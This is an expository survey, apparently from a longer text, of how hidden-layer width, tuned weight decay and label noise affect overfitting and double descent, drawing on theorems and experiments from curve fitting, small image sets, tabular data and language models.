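The proof is short once one has a formula for the error. We can write the true function as a sum of independent patterns, the first being those that random units reproduce most easily. Let vᵢ² be the squared size of pattern i in the true function, and let Lᵢ, between 0 and 1, be the share of it that the trained network captures. Write z for the sum of the Lᵢ and q for the sum of their squares. Simon and colleagues' formula then rearranges to

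E = (σ² + A + B/(m − q)) / (1 − q/n − C/(m − q))

where A is the sum of vᵢ²(1 − Lᵢ)², B is (z − q) times the sum of vᵢ²Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), and C is (z − q)²/n. None of A, B, C and q is negative.

If we widen the layer and raise λ just enough to keep every Lᵢ the same, then A, B, C and q stay the same too. Only m changes, and a larger m makes the numerator smaller and the denominator larger, so the error falls. Choosing the best λ for the new width can only lower it further.

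The gain from extra units shrinks quickly, as an invented example shows. With n = 100, z = 40, q = 30, σ² = 0.04, A = 0.02, B = 0.3 and C = 1, the error is 0.115 for 50 units, 0.094 for 100 and 0.0863 for 1,000, compared with 0.0857 for an infinite layer. Past the threshold, extra units bring the network closer to its infinite limit but do not allow it to learn more in total, because the shares Lᵢ can never add up to more than the number of training points.

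The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The hidden units are independent random draws, and training never changes them. The comparison is between random layers of different widths, so it does not show that a wide random layer beats a narrow trained one.
- Someone has found the best λ at every width. In practice one has to estimate it from data. For large samples of the linear model, Hastie and colleagues proved that leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each point on a model fitted to all the others, does as well as knowing the best value. With a fixed λ, the error can still peak.
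- The patterns behave like independent normal random variables. Simon and colleagues assumed this and derived the formula for E without a full proof, so what they proved rigorously is a property of the formula. Ruben and colleagues report that Defilippis and others have since justified the assumption for a single network, with explicit limits on the error.
- The error is the mean squared error, averaged over data sets, and the noise has the same variance everywhere. One particular data set may still favour a narrower layer.

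The second assumption causes the most trouble in practice. The third looks harmless, since the formula closely matched experiments with 256 CIFAR-10 images and random rectified linear units.

Much of the evidence for wide networks comes from training with no weight decay, so it matters whether the best λ is close to zero. Simon and colleagues answered this for infinitely wide layers on problems where pattern strengths fall off as 1/i^α and the squared sizes vᵢ² as 1/i^β. As n grows, the best fit approaches zero training error exactly when

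relative noise ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1))

Relative noise is the noise variance divided by the test error that would remain with no noise and no weight decay. With α = 1.5 and β = 1.8, the limit is 0.4. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographed house numbers, almost exact fits were best, but not after label noise was added. Applying the theorem without tuning λ therefore requires the most care when measurements are noisy.

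### When training also changes the hidden layer

In an ordinary network, training also moves the hidden units' input weights. How far they move depends on the scale of the output weights. Suppose the network's output has to change by about 1 and all m units contribute in the same direction. If the output weights are of size 1/√m, each unit's output needs to change by only about 1/√m, because m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. With 10,000 units, that is about 0.01. If the output weights are of size 1/m, each unit's output has to change by about 1.

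The first scale leads to lazy training. As the layer widens, the hidden units barely change, and the network becomes a linear model whose inputs are the slopes of the network's output with respect to each weight at the start of training. Gradient descent then finds the exact fit closest to the starting weights, and the results above on minimum-norm solutions and random features apply approximately. The second scale leads to feature learning, where the hidden units adapt to the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features at this scale.

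Feature learning matters most when random units suit the problem badly. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) considers networks in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples are all large and of similar size. With a fixed random hidden layer, such a network can learn only the linear part of the true function. If y depends on the square of one input, for example, adding units in proportion to the data doesn't help, however well one tunes λ. Simon and colleagues' theorem still holds, but the network approaches a poor limit.

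A single gradient step on the hidden layer finds one useful direction in the input, and only if the true function has a linear part. Moniri and Hassani found that if the first and second step sizes grow with the width m as m^a and m^b, with a and b below 0.5, the second step can add b/(0.5 − a) directions, rounded down. This is 2 when a = 0.3 and b = 0.45, and 0 when a = b = 0.2. With suitable step sizes, the second step can also find directions in which the true function has no linear part, but only if it reuses the same examples. The step size therefore has to grow with the width for a wide layer to learn features, which is one reason why comparisons of width at a fixed step size are hard to interpret.

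The fit that training finds also depends on the network's structure and starting weights. Vardi's survey describes linear networks of k layers in which each unit connects to only one unit in the next layer. When they learn to classify, they tend towards solutions that use few inputs, whereas the minimum-norm solution spreads the weight over many. If the starting weights are large and training stops at a fixed accuracy, they tend towards small squared weights instead. The result for classification with rectified linear units is weaker. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights tend towards a direction that satisfies necessary but not sufficient conditions for being the smallest weights that classify every example with a given margin.

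Weight decay also has a less secure basis here. Even in lazy training, very weak weight decay selects the same exact fit as plain gradient descent only if the starting weights are zero. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) argues that people apply such practices by default to networks that learn features, where the theory behind them no longer holds. Simon and colleagues' theorem has no counterpart for these networks. Ruben and colleagues note that some experiments with averages of trained networks have contradicted the rule that bigger is better. They suggest that feature learning is the cause, since lazy networks should follow the rule.

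Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, analysed a simple case with a trained hidden layer, in which the units square their input and the output weights are all equal. If W is the table of hidden weights, with one column for each unit, the output depends on W only through the d-by-d table Z = WWᵀ, where d is the number of inputs. A layer of d units can already produce every possible Z, so further units add no new functions. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared hidden weights, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries of Z, so the penalty for a given function is the same at any width. Weight decay also favours functions that depend on few directions.

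Width still affects whether training finds the best of these functions. Martin and colleagues calculated that above a certain width, which is below d, training reaches the lowest possible value of training error plus penalty. Narrower networks can get stuck at higher values. Adding units beyond that width doesn't change the result, so it doesn't affect overfitting. Label noise still does, and with noisy labels the test error showed a double descent as the number of examples grew. The calculation replaces the data with a Gaussian stand-in and uses some unproved simplifications, which Martin and colleagues checked against simulations.

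## When a wider network does worse

Simon and colleagues proved that adding random units never makes predictions worse if each width uses its best weight decay. In practice, people often train with no weight decay, or with the same value at every width. A wider network can then predict worse than a narrower one, and noisy training data make this more likely.

### Noise and the height of the peak

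In a linear model, the same noise does about ten times as much damage near the interpolation threshold as it does with half as many weights as points. A peak can also appear when the measurements contain no noise. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied a true function of p independent inputs and a model that receives only d random combinations of them. Making the model larger means raising d. The part of the function that the model cannot represent varies from point to point like noise, so the model behaves as if the noise variance were

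σ² + (1 − d/p) r²

where r² is the sum of the squared true weights. The table applies the large-sample formulas to this model, with r² = 1 and twice as many inputs as training points. The errors are squared distances from the true function, and always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Weights per training point | No noise | Noise variance 0.2 | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 1, best weight decay |
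|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 5.50 | 7.30 | 14.50 | 0.91 |
| 1.1 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 15.00 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The first three columns of errors come from models without weight decay. Their predictions get much worse when the number of weights per point rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and more noise makes this increase in error larger. With the best weight decay, the error has no peak and falls with each increase in size.

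The reason is easiest to see when the model uses all d inputs. Each independent direction in the data then adds

(λ² r²/d + σ² s²) / (s² + λ)²

to the expected error, where s again measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction. With λ = 0 this is σ²/s², which is enormous in the weakest directions near the threshold. The best λ is dσ²/r², so noisier data need a stronger penalty. At that value the error in each direction is σ²/(s² + λ), which can never exceed r²/d, the cost of ignoring the direction altogether.

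Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved that with the best regularization strength λ for each model size d, a larger model never has a higher expected error, whatever the true weights and the number of training points. They found the same in experiments with random rectified linear units on 500 images of clothing. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, tuned weight decay made the test error fall almost steadily with size. The best weight decay varied with network size, so tuning it once and then changing the width may bring back the peak in test error.

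Even with a tuned λ, an extra observation can raise the expected error if some measurements are much noisier than others. In a counterexample from the same paper, 98% of observations measure one weight exactly and 2% measure another with an error of 20 in either direction. With the best λ in each case, the expected error is slightly higher with two observations (above 8.179) than with one (below 8.157), because the same λ applies to both weights.

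### Benign, tempered and catastrophic fits

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, give these three terms exact definitions, based on what happens to the expected test error as the number of training points grows:

- In a benign fit, the error approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest possible value.
- In a tempered fit, it approaches a finite value above σ².
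- In a catastrophic fit, it grows without limit, or approaches random guessing in a classification problem.

Predicting with the nearest training point is tempered. The prediction copies that point's noise, so the test error approaches 2σ² as points are added. Joining the points with straight lines is also tempered. At a fraction t of the way between two neighbours, the noise in the prediction has variance ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages two thirds of σ² over the gap. The test point's own noise adds another σ², so with a noise variance of 0.04 the test error approaches 0.067. High-order polynomials that pass through every point and minimum-norm fits at the interpolation threshold are catastrophic.

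*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett et al., 2019) gives conditions under which minimum-norm linear regression can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. Roughly, the inputs need a few strong directions, which can represent the true function, and many weak ones, which can absorb the noise. The weak directions must far outnumber the training points, and the sum of their variances must be small compared with the number of points.

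Suppose there are n training points and N weak directions of equal variance. Each point has its own combination of values in the weak directions, and the fit absorbs that point's noise by adding a small multiple of this combination to the weights. A new point's combination is almost at right angles to all the others, so when N is much larger than n, the absorbed noise hardly affects its prediction. The expected squared error from this noise is about σ²n/(N − n), where σ² is the noise variance. With 100 training points, this error equals the noise variance for 200 weak directions but is only about 1% of it for 10,000.

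The weak directions also act like weight decay of strength Nv on the strong ones, so their total variance must be small. With 100 points, 10,000 weak directions and v = 0.001, the strength is 10, and the estimate along a strong direction with variance 1 shrinks to about 91% of its value without the decay. With v = 0.1, the strength is 1,000 and the estimate shrinks to about 9%.

The error can fall far below its peak and still be high. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, fitted linear models to 50 points after adding 100 to some of the training values. With far more inputs than points, the minimum-norm fit predicted clean data better than several methods designed to resist outliers. In some of these simulations, all the inputs were independent and equally strong. With 3,000 such inputs, a minimum-norm fit to 50 clean points captures less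 than 2% of the true squared weights, so the method may have done better mainly because its predictions were close to zero.

### Why few inputs are the hard case

A network with one input cannot easily provide the weak directions that a benign fit needs. All its hidden units compute functions of the same number, so every unit gives similar outputs for two nearby inputs. To confine the noise to one point, the curve must jump to the noisy value and return before it reaches the next point. With 100 points between 0 and 1 and noise of 0.2, a spike that fills a fifth of the gap between neighbours has slopes of about 200. Training that favours small weights avoids such slopes, so the noise at each point affects the curve all the way to the neighbouring points.

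With many input variables, most new points are far from every training point, so fitting noise at one point has less effect elsewhere. Mallinar and colleagues note that many proofs of benign overfitting assume fewer training points than inputs, or about as many. This assumption eventually fails if the number of inputs stays fixed as the data accumulate.

They calculated the effect for infinitely wide networks of rectified linear units in lazy training. With d inputs and an exact fit, the test error approaches about

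σ² (1 + 1/d)

The noise adds about 10% to the lowest possible error with ten inputs and 1% with a hundred. With one input, the approximate formula gives a test error of 2σ². This is probably too high, because another method with the same formula approaches straight-line interpolation, whose test error is 1.67σ². Units with a smoother curve can give catastrophic fits instead.

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied the exact fit with the smallest weights for a network with one input and one hidden layer. They proved that overfitting is tempered in average absolute error but catastrophic in average squared error. The error is modest over most of the range, but occasional tall spikes dominate the squared error.

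As a rough calculation, suppose the curve extends a steep segment from each side of a gap until the two lines meet. For the spike to reach a height t, measured in units of the noise, each segment must join two points about t times closer together than usual. If the points are placed at random, the chance of this is roughly 1/t². The average height of the spikes is then finite, but their average squared height keeps growing slowly as more points create more chances for a tall spike.

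Extra hidden units do not prevent the error that comes from fitting noise, because a very wide network would already learn the smallest-weight fit. A narrower network that cannot fit the noisy points exactly may predict better, as may the same wide network with weight decay or fewer training steps. Methods that leave larger weights, as conjugate gradient did in Caruana and colleagues' experiment, can do even worse. Without noise, the only error comes from how the curve fills the gaps between training points.

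Trained networks of ordinary design also tend to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide convolutional network to classify CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles, with some labels flipped. When the network fit the training labels exactly, its test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and adding training images did not remove the effect. In another test, they trained similar networks on photographs of the digits 0 and 1, again with some wrong labels, but stopped training early. The test error then approached zero as the data grew.

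In an experiment that tracked error during training, the true function was a constant 1 on five inputs and the noise had variance 1. For every training set size, the network came close to the lowest possible test error early on. Once its training error fell below the noise variance, the test error rose for the rest of training and settled at a level that more data did not reduce. When training error on noisy measurements falls below the known noise level, it is therefore sensible to check whether stopping earlier gives better predictions.

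### Many wrong labels for the sample size

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough label noise, the test loss can rise again after the second descent, which they call a final ascent. The best width is then intermediate, as in the traditional U-shaped curve, though it can lie well beyond the interpolation threshold.

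They first derived the effect in a simple network with d inputs, a random hidden layer whose units just add up their weighted inputs, and trained output weights with weight decay. The quantity that matters is the noise variance divided by the number of training points per input, which they call κ. When there are many points per input, their formula for the error amounts to an average over the input directions of

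(1 − h)² + κ h²

where h is the share of the true weight that the network recovers. The first term is the missed signal and the second is the learned noise. The best share is 1/(1 + κ), so with κ = 0.5 the network should recover two thirds of each true weight.

Adding units pushes h above this value. Each extra unit strengthens the signal that reaches the output weights, so smaller output weights can produce the same function. The same weight decay therefore restrains a wide network less than a narrow one. As the width grows, h approaches 1 and the error approaches κ.

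The table gives the errors from these formulas for κ = 0.5. One column keeps weight decay fixed, and the other increases it in proportion to the width. The two columns have the same weight decay at two units per input. Always predicting zero would again give an error of 1.

| Hidden units per input | Error, fixed weight decay | Error, weight decay proportional to width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
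| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

In this model, the final ascent comes from holding weight decay fixed, so it does not contradict the theorems about tuned weight decay, which compare each width at its own best weight decay. The model also explains why Xue and colleagues found that stronger fixed weight decay makes the ascent more pronounced. A stronger penalty lowers the error at intermediate widths, but the error still approaches κ as width goes to infinity.

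Trained networks behaved in broadly the same way. Xue and colleagues varied the width of networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, and of deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For one set of CIFAR-10 networks trained with 20% wrong labels, the test loss followed a double descent with a weight decay of 0.0005 and showed a final ascent with 0.001. The ascent also depended on the amount of data. With 60% wrong labels and a weight decay of 0.001, it appeared when they used a twentieth of the training images, but not with half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10.

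The final ascent also depends on the kind of label error. On the full CIFAR-10 data set, the loss had no final ascent when 40% of the labels were wrong at random, but 30% was enough to cause one when the errors depended on the true class, as human mistakes usually do. Special training methods for noisy labels sometimes made the ascent worse, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the methods' strong regularising effect.

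They also tried removing weights at random before training. In the theory, training only a fraction q of a layer's weights has the same effect as multiplying weight decay by 1/q. With a fixed width and many wrong labels, networks with some weights removed had a lower test loss than full ones, and on CIFAR-10 removing weights worked better than adjusting weight decay. Wide layers with very few weights left had the lowest losses. So even when many labels are wrong, a narrow layer is not necessarily the best choice.

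### Arithmetic with wrong answers

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a second descent in almost every setting they tried, even with many wrong labels. Their networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained the networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums and gave a chosen share of that half random wrong answers. The networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units and trained for 200,000 passes through the data.

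Test accuracy fell near the interpolation threshold and then rose with width, even though the wider networks also fitted all the wrong answers. This happened with several types of hidden unit, three training methods and different shares of wrong answers, and also for subtraction and multiplication. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to wider networks, as expected if weight decay limits what a network can memorise.

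With two types of hidden unit, test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain width. Networks that had to treat a + b and b + a identically could not memorise random errors, because the two sums usually had different wrong answers. The accuracy of these networks varied irregularly with width, and raising weight decay helped more than adding units.

Memorising the errors still lowered test accuracy. Each hidden unit in these networks develops weights that rise and fall like a wave, and the correct rule relies on one dominant wave per unit. When Liu and Lu kept only the dominant waves, test accuracy rose close to 100%, far above that of the full network, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The wide network had learned the rule, but its output mixed the rule with memorised errors. Separating the two required knowing the form of the rule in advance, and a more general method that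 removed whole units helped much less.

Several differences between the two studies could explain their different results. Addition has an exact rule that a small part of the network can represent, whereas the true function in image classification is much harder to specify. Liu and Lu mostly report test accuracy, while Xue and colleagues mainly plot test loss, which also penalises overconfident mistakes. The range of widths may matter too. The network with 4,097 units had about 1.4 million weights, roughly twice the product of the number of training examples and the number of outputs, so a final ascent could still appear at greater widths.

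Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, found that size helped on images. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained networks with two, four and six hidden layers. The deeper networks also had more units in total. All three eventually fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest network's test loss fell again after rising, starting at about 7,000 passes through the data. The experiment cannot separate the effects of depth and width because both changed together, but it shows that networks that fit the same noisy data equally well can predict quite differently.

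### Language models on a fixed amount of text

The success of very large language models is weak evidence about over-parameterised networks, because most of these models train on far more text than they have weights. A common recipe uses about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and developers who want a model that needs little compute to run may use up to 2,000.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested the opposite situation by training language models of 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on only 200 million tokens, repeating the text several times. The largest model had seven weights per token, 140 times as many as the common recipe allows.

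With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the model with 1.4 billion weights had a higher test loss than the one with 600 million, even though the step size and number of passes were tuned for each size. Tuning weight decay as well gave best values of 0.8 for 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for the two largest models. With these values, the test loss fell with every increase in size, and the largest model matched what the standard recipe would achieve with about twice as much text.

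The rise in weight decay from 0.8 to 3.2 overstates how much more shrinkage the larger models needed. In this training method, each step shrinks the weights by the weight decay times the step size, and the larger models used a smaller step size. At the starting step size, the shrinkage per step was 0.24% for the smallest model, 0.48% for the next and 0.32% for the two largest. These are all far above the 0.01% to 0.03% that the usual weight decay gives at the same step sizes.

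Kim, Kotha and colleagues also estimated the lowest loss that increasing size alone could reach. The curve they fitted to the four tuned models levelled off at a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the standard recipe. This prediction for an infinitely large model is shaky, because the curve has three adjustable constants and only four data points. However, averaging the predictions of three models of 300 million weights gave a lower loss than 3.43, so several medium-sized models may make better use of limited text than one huge one. In random-feature models with tuned weight decay, by contrast, one large network is never worse than several smaller ones with the same total number of units.

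The best settings for an averaged model also differed from those for a single model. Large groups did better when their members were trained with more passes through the text and about half the weight decay. Each member overfitted more on its own, but averaging removed much of the resulting variance.

In a related experiment, they continued training an existing model of 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Weight decay didn't help, but repeating the text and averaging several models improved accuracy. So the best weight decay for a large network depends on its size, its starting point and the amount of new data.

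## What widening does with ten to a few hundred samples

Most of the evidence for wide layers comes from datasets of thousands of images, which are much larger than 20 measurements of a curve or a table of 200 cases. Small datasets like these also often have only a few input variables, and that is when noise does the most harm to an exact fit. Experiments at this scale have used known curves, small sets of images and tables of real measurements.

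### Ten or twenty points on a known curve

Zhao reported one of the most striking results in favour of a very wide layer. The data were 10 or 20 noise-free points from each of three curves: sin(x) between −π and π, sin(x)/x ("sinc") between −10 and 10, and the polynomial (63x⁵ − 70x³ + 15x)/8 between −1 and 1.

Each hidden unit computed a bell-shaped bump, exp(−z²), with z = β(wx − b). Here w is the input weight, b the offset and β an extra adjustable slope. Each output weight was +1 or −1, picked at random, and stayed the same throughout. Training adjusted the other numbers by Monte Carlo search, a form of random trial and error that needs no gradients:

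1. Pick one w, b or β at random and propose a new value within an allowed range.
2. Recompute that unit's output at every training point, and from this the training error.
3. Keep the new value if the training error has not risen. Otherwise restore the old one.
4. Repeat until the root-mean-square training error falls below 0.0001.

The allowed ranges keep each bump smooth, because its second derivative is never more than 2β²w². For the sinc curve, w had to stay between −1 and 1, and the best limit on β was about 0.5. The narrowest bump these ranges allow falls to 37% of its height at a distance of 2 from its centre. Twenty points between −10 and 10 are about 1 apart, so no single unit can produce a spike that fits between two neighbours. Many units together can still produce one, because the output weights do not shrink as the layer widens. The largest possible second derivative of the whole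 network rises from 50 with 100 units to 500 with 1,000.

To choose the limit on β, Zhao trained 500 networks from different random starts at each candidate value and picked the limit at which their curves lay closest to the average curve. Different networks fill the gaps between data points differently, so a wide spread is a sign of error. This method needs neither a validation set nor the true curve, and the limits chosen this way were close to those with the smallest true error. Choosing the limit that gave the smoothest curves worked less well. For the polynomial with 20 points, it gave an error of 0.014, compared with 0.0029 at the best limit.

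The table shows the root-mean-square distance from the true curve, in units of 0.0001. The last column is for a spline, a smooth chain of polynomial pieces that passes through the points.

| Curve and number of points | 100 units | 1,000 units | Ratio | Average of 500 networks with 100 units | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x), 10 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 0.53 | 3.2 |
| sin(x)/x, 10 | 45 | 26 | 1.7 | 24 | 150 |
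| Polynomial, 10 | 250 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 | 820 |
| sin(x), 20 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| sin(x)/x, 20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.36 | 11 |
| Polynomial, 20 | 29 | 10 | 2.9 | 29 | 130 |

Zhao says that going from 100 to 1,000 units can improve the precision "by up to threefold". That is about right as a maximum, but the typical gain is smaller. The geometric mean of the six ratios is 1.9, and two of them are barely above 1. Those two are weak evidence about width, because training stopped at an error of 0.0001 and the 100-unit networks were already close to that. This stopping rule may also have limited the 1,000-unit network on ten points of sin(x), so a stricter rule might have given a ratio above 3.5.

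On each of the three curves, a network with 100 units trained on 20 points matched or beat one with 1,000 units trained on 10 points. On the sinc curve, its error was about 20 times smaller.

Averaging 500 networks of 100 units beat a single network of 1,000 units in four of the six cases, but the average uses 50,000 units in total. An average of only ten networks would use the same number of units as the wide network. We can estimate its error because averaging removes the differences between networks but not the error they all share. With ten points, the estimate is 1.5 for sin(x) and 27 for the sinc curve, compared with 1.3 and 26 for one network of 1,000 units. So for these two curves, widening the layer tenfold helped about as much as averaging ten narrower networks. For the polynomial, averaging did not help at all, so nearly all the error was common to the 500 networks. Widening still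 cut the error by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9, so it must have changed the curve the networks had in common.

The type of unit mattered much more than the width. With units that compute zⁿ for n of 5 or more, Zhao fitted the polynomial from ten points with an error of about 0.0001, over 200 times smaller than the error with 100 bell-shaped units. On the sinc curve, units that compute z⁶ had an error of 0.16, about 35 times that of the bell-shaped units. The best type of unit therefore depends on the true function, and someone with ten points rarely knows which type that is.

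None of the networks in the table is small. Zhao reports that with 20 units or fewer, training could not reach an error of 0.0001 on the 20 sinc points in a reasonable time. This may be a limit of the search rather than of small networks, since a network of a few bumps has little freedom when its output weights are stuck at ±1 and its slopes are limited. Caruana and colleagues got a good fit to 21 noisy points with two tanh units, though they did not require such a small training error. The experiment shows that 1,000 units did no worse than 100, but not whether a well-trained network of 5 or 10 units would have done better.

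The data also had no noise, so an exact fit could only help. Noise with a standard deviation of just 0.01 would be larger than every network error in the table except those for the polynomial with ten points. In Zhao's test with 100 noisy points from the sinc curve, training stopped after 100,000 steps per unit, and networks from different starts agreed on a curve that was visibly wrong. The curve was further off with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 than with 0.1. At 0.1, the limit on β at which the networks disagreed least was still close to the best one. But the amount of disagreement no longer indicated the size of the error, because the noise had pulled all the networks in the same direction.

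The noisy test did not compare widths, so it does not show whether the gain from 1,000 units would survive noise. The formula for linear regression suggests the gain would be hard to detect. If the fit has about ten effective weights, noise of 0.1 on 100 points causes an error of about 0.1 × √(10/100), or 0.03. That is more than ten times the error of the 1,000-unit network on ten noise-free points of the same curve.

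### Sixteen images and the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, asked whether a wide network predicts well on few data because of its structure or because of how training sets its weights. They used pairs of classes, such as the handwritten digits 0 and 7 or photographs of birds and ships, with at most 32 digits or 24 photographs. They used both stochastic gradient descent and a method called "guess and check" to find networks that classified every training image correctly. Guess and check draws all the weights at random, and redraws them until the network meets that condition.

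Guess and check shows what a typical exact fit looks like without any training. It also required small data sets, because a random labelling is correct once in 65,536 tries for 16 images and about once in 4.3 billion for 32.

Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that gradient descent and guess and check gave networks of similar quality, and concluded that this quality depends mostly on the network's structure. Peleg and Hein traced the finding to the starting weights. Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they trained 2,000 small convolutional networks by gradient descent from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done. Average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess and check was unaffected, because multiplying a layer's weights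 by a positive constant in these networks changes the size of the outputs but not which class the network predicts.

Large starting weights did harm because they produced large outputs, so the loss was already close to zero once the network classified all 16 images correctly. The gradient was then tiny, and training almost stopped. The boundary between the classes stayed where the random start had left it, close to some of the training images. With smaller starting weights, training continued and moved the boundary away from those images. On 16 images, the scale of the starting weights made a difference of almost 13 percentage points.

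The next experiment varied the width of three kinds of network from about a sixth of the standard size to the full size. With gradient descent, wider networks predicted better in every case. With guess and check, width made almost no difference, apart from a slight gain for one kind of network on photographs. The chance that a random network fitted the training images was the same at every width. Widening therefore helped gradient descent find unusually good fits, with boundaries further from the training images, without making bad fits more common among the random networks.

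When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fit all of them and predicted well. So good settings of its weights existed, but training on a few dozen images did not find them. Peleg and Hein suggest that a better training method might remove the need for wide layers.

Adding layers had the opposite effect. Random networks that fitted the data predicted worse as they got deeper, and deeper networks were less likely to fit by chance. Gradient descent made up for this on easy pairs such as 0 and 7, but not on harder ones such as 3 and 5. With a few dozen examples, someone who wants a larger network should therefore add width before depth.

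These experiments are only a limited guide to curve fitting, for two reasons. The labels were nearly free of errors, so fitting them exactly did little harm. Even the narrowest network could fit any labelling of the training images, so the experiments compare only networks that are large for their data.

### From 30 to 600 images

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Guess and check would take far too long at that size, so they restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves randomly among these settings and avoids accuracy combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches very rare ones. The longest run took 645 hours.

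The networks had one small convolutional layer followed by a hidden layer of 64 or 128 units. The wider network had 151,862 weights, or about 250 per training image even with 600 images. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The "typical fit" columns are for the most common kind of network among those that classify every training image correctly.

| Data and number of training images | Typical fit, 64 units | Typical fit, 128 units | Gradient descent, 64 units | Gradient descent, 128 units |
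|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5 | 30.9 | 58.7 | 59.5 |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7 | 33.4 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

Doubling the width raised accuracy with gradient descent in all six rows, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. Most of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single gain. With stochastic gradient descent, the wider network was also more accurate all six times, by 2.1 to 7.5 points. These gains are small compared with the almost 25 points that the 64-unit network gained from training on 300 digits instead of 30.

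Gradient descent's advantage over a typical fit shrank as the data grew. For 64 units, it fell from 30 points with 30 digit images to 17 with 300 and 14 with 600. For a deeper network, however, the advantage on digits rose from 8 points with 300 images to 13 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce. With few examples, many very different networks fit the data, and more examples rule out most of the bad ones. On this view, a result about width from 60,000 images need not hold for 60, because the training method has far more influence on the outcome with so few images.

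Typical fits also improved with width in five of the six rows here, an improvement Peleg and Hein had not found. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and data. The weights in their networks could take only two values, which may also contribute.

Two other image experiments gave similar results. Zhao trained networks on 600 handwritten digits by Monte Carlo search, and average accuracy rose from 89.3% with 1,000 units to 90.1% with 3,000. The required safety margin differed between the two networks, so the gain is not due to width alone. Choosing settings by how much the networks disagreed did not work in this test, because disagreement kept falling as the limit on β tightened, while accuracy peaked and then dropped. Zhao therefore chose the settings by their accuracy on the test images, which makes the reported accuracy somewhat too high.

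Karakasis and Sidiropoulos tested the widest range of widths, training networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or all 60,000 digits, with no explicit regularisation. Ten units or fewer were enough for an exact fit. Beyond that, the test error fell steadily with width at every sample size, though more slowly with fewer images. This was true even with 100 images, where the widest network had almost 80,000 weights per image. Each digit has 784 input pixels and its label is almost always right, so this is close to the most favourable case for a wide layer on a small sample.

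### Tables of real measurements

Data from medicine, farming or engineering usually have far fewer inputs than images do, and much more noise. Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, tested large networks on 116 such tables. The median table had 601 cases, a quarter had about 200 or fewer, and the smallest had ten. Every network had ten hidden layers of 100 units, and there were on average 155 weights per training case. They used the same settings for every table and trained without early stopping. Most networks fitted their training data perfectly.

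Random forests, which average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, had won an earlier comparison of 147 methods on the same tables. They were more accurate than the networks on 72 of the 116 tables, and by 2.4 percentage points on average over all of them. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, reduced the gap to 1.5 points. The gap tended to be smallest on the tables with the least noise. Even on small, noisy data, these large networks were only modestly less accurate than random forests.

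Olson and colleagues attribute the good results to averaging. They trained a network on 400 noisy points with two inputs and split its last hidden layer into eight overlapping sub-networks. Each sub-network fitted all 400 points and had a test accuracy of 79% to 82%, while the whole network reached 85%. The sub-networks made partly different mistakes, and adding up their outputs cancelled some of them. But Olson and colleagues did not vary the width, so their results cannot show whether 20 units per layer would have matched the random forest.

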